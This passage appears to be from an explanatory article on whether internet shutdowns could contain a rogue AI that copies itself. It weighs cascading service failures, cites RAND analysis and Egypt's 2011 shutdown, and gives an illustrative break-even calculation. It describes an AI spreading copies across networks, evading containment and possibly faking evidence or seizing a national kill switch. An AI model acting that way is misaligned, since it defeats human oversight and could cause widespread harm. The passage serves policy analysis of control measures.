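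Cutting off the internet across a country or the world is the best-known drastic measure. Its main advantage is that nobody would have to find every copy of the AI first. Copies could no longer send commands or spread over the network, and people would gain time to search for them. If the alternative were permanent loss of control, even enormous damage from the shutdown could be worth accepting. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible plan to do this might deter an AI that was weighing its chances of success.

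The objection to a wide disconnection is that it would itself cause the cascade of lost services it was meant to prevent. When a single Canadian carrier failed in 2022, payments stopped across the country even though rival networks were still working. A deliberate shutdown would take down the rival networks too. Banks and hospitals would lose their cloud systems, and grid operators might lose contact with unattended sites just when they needed to watch them. The shutdown would also cut defenders off from one another, and its effects would worsen as fuel and other stocks ran down.

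Cutting connections might not work. In a 2025 study for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three global options against a rogue AI: fighting it with more limited AI systems, shutting down the internet, and damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considered a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI, but concedes that the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere.

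National shutdowns are possible. Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for about five days in 2011, which was fairly easy because a few companies carried most of the traffic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put the direct cost at about $90 million. A country that now runs its payments and hospitals on cloud services would lose much more, and a shutdown would be harder to organise in a country with thousands of separate networks. A few surviving connections hardly mattered in Egypt, where the government wanted to stop people from communicating, but they might matter a great deal when the aim is to contain an AI that can copy itself.

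The disagreement depends at least as much on whether a shutdown would succeed as on how dangerous the AI is. Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm, an uncontrolled AI would do 100, and the warning has a 20% chance of being correct. If the shutdown stops a real threat half the time, it prevents 10 units of harm on average and is worthwhile. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, it prevents 0.4 units on average and does more harm than good. With these invented figures, the shutdown breaks even at a success rate of 5%. A shutdown that leaves working copies of the AI behind could easily fall below that.

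There is a case for trying narrower measures first, such as revoking credentials or closing the data centres where the AI is known to be running. They cause less disruption if the warning is false, so officials can use them sooner, when the AI has had less time to spread. A wider disconnection makes more sense if narrow measures have failed and there is good reason to think the AI's remaining copies depend on the network.

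If water and power companies can work in isolation for weeks, a wide disconnection does less damage, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one when necessary. They might also be more likely to order one by mistake. An attacker, or the AI itself, could try to provoke a shutdown with false evidence, or could take over the system that carries it out. A single switch for a whole country's internet would be an exceptionally powerful management plane. Leaving each operator to disconnect its own network would avoid creating a central switch that could be taken over, but it would be slower and less complete.
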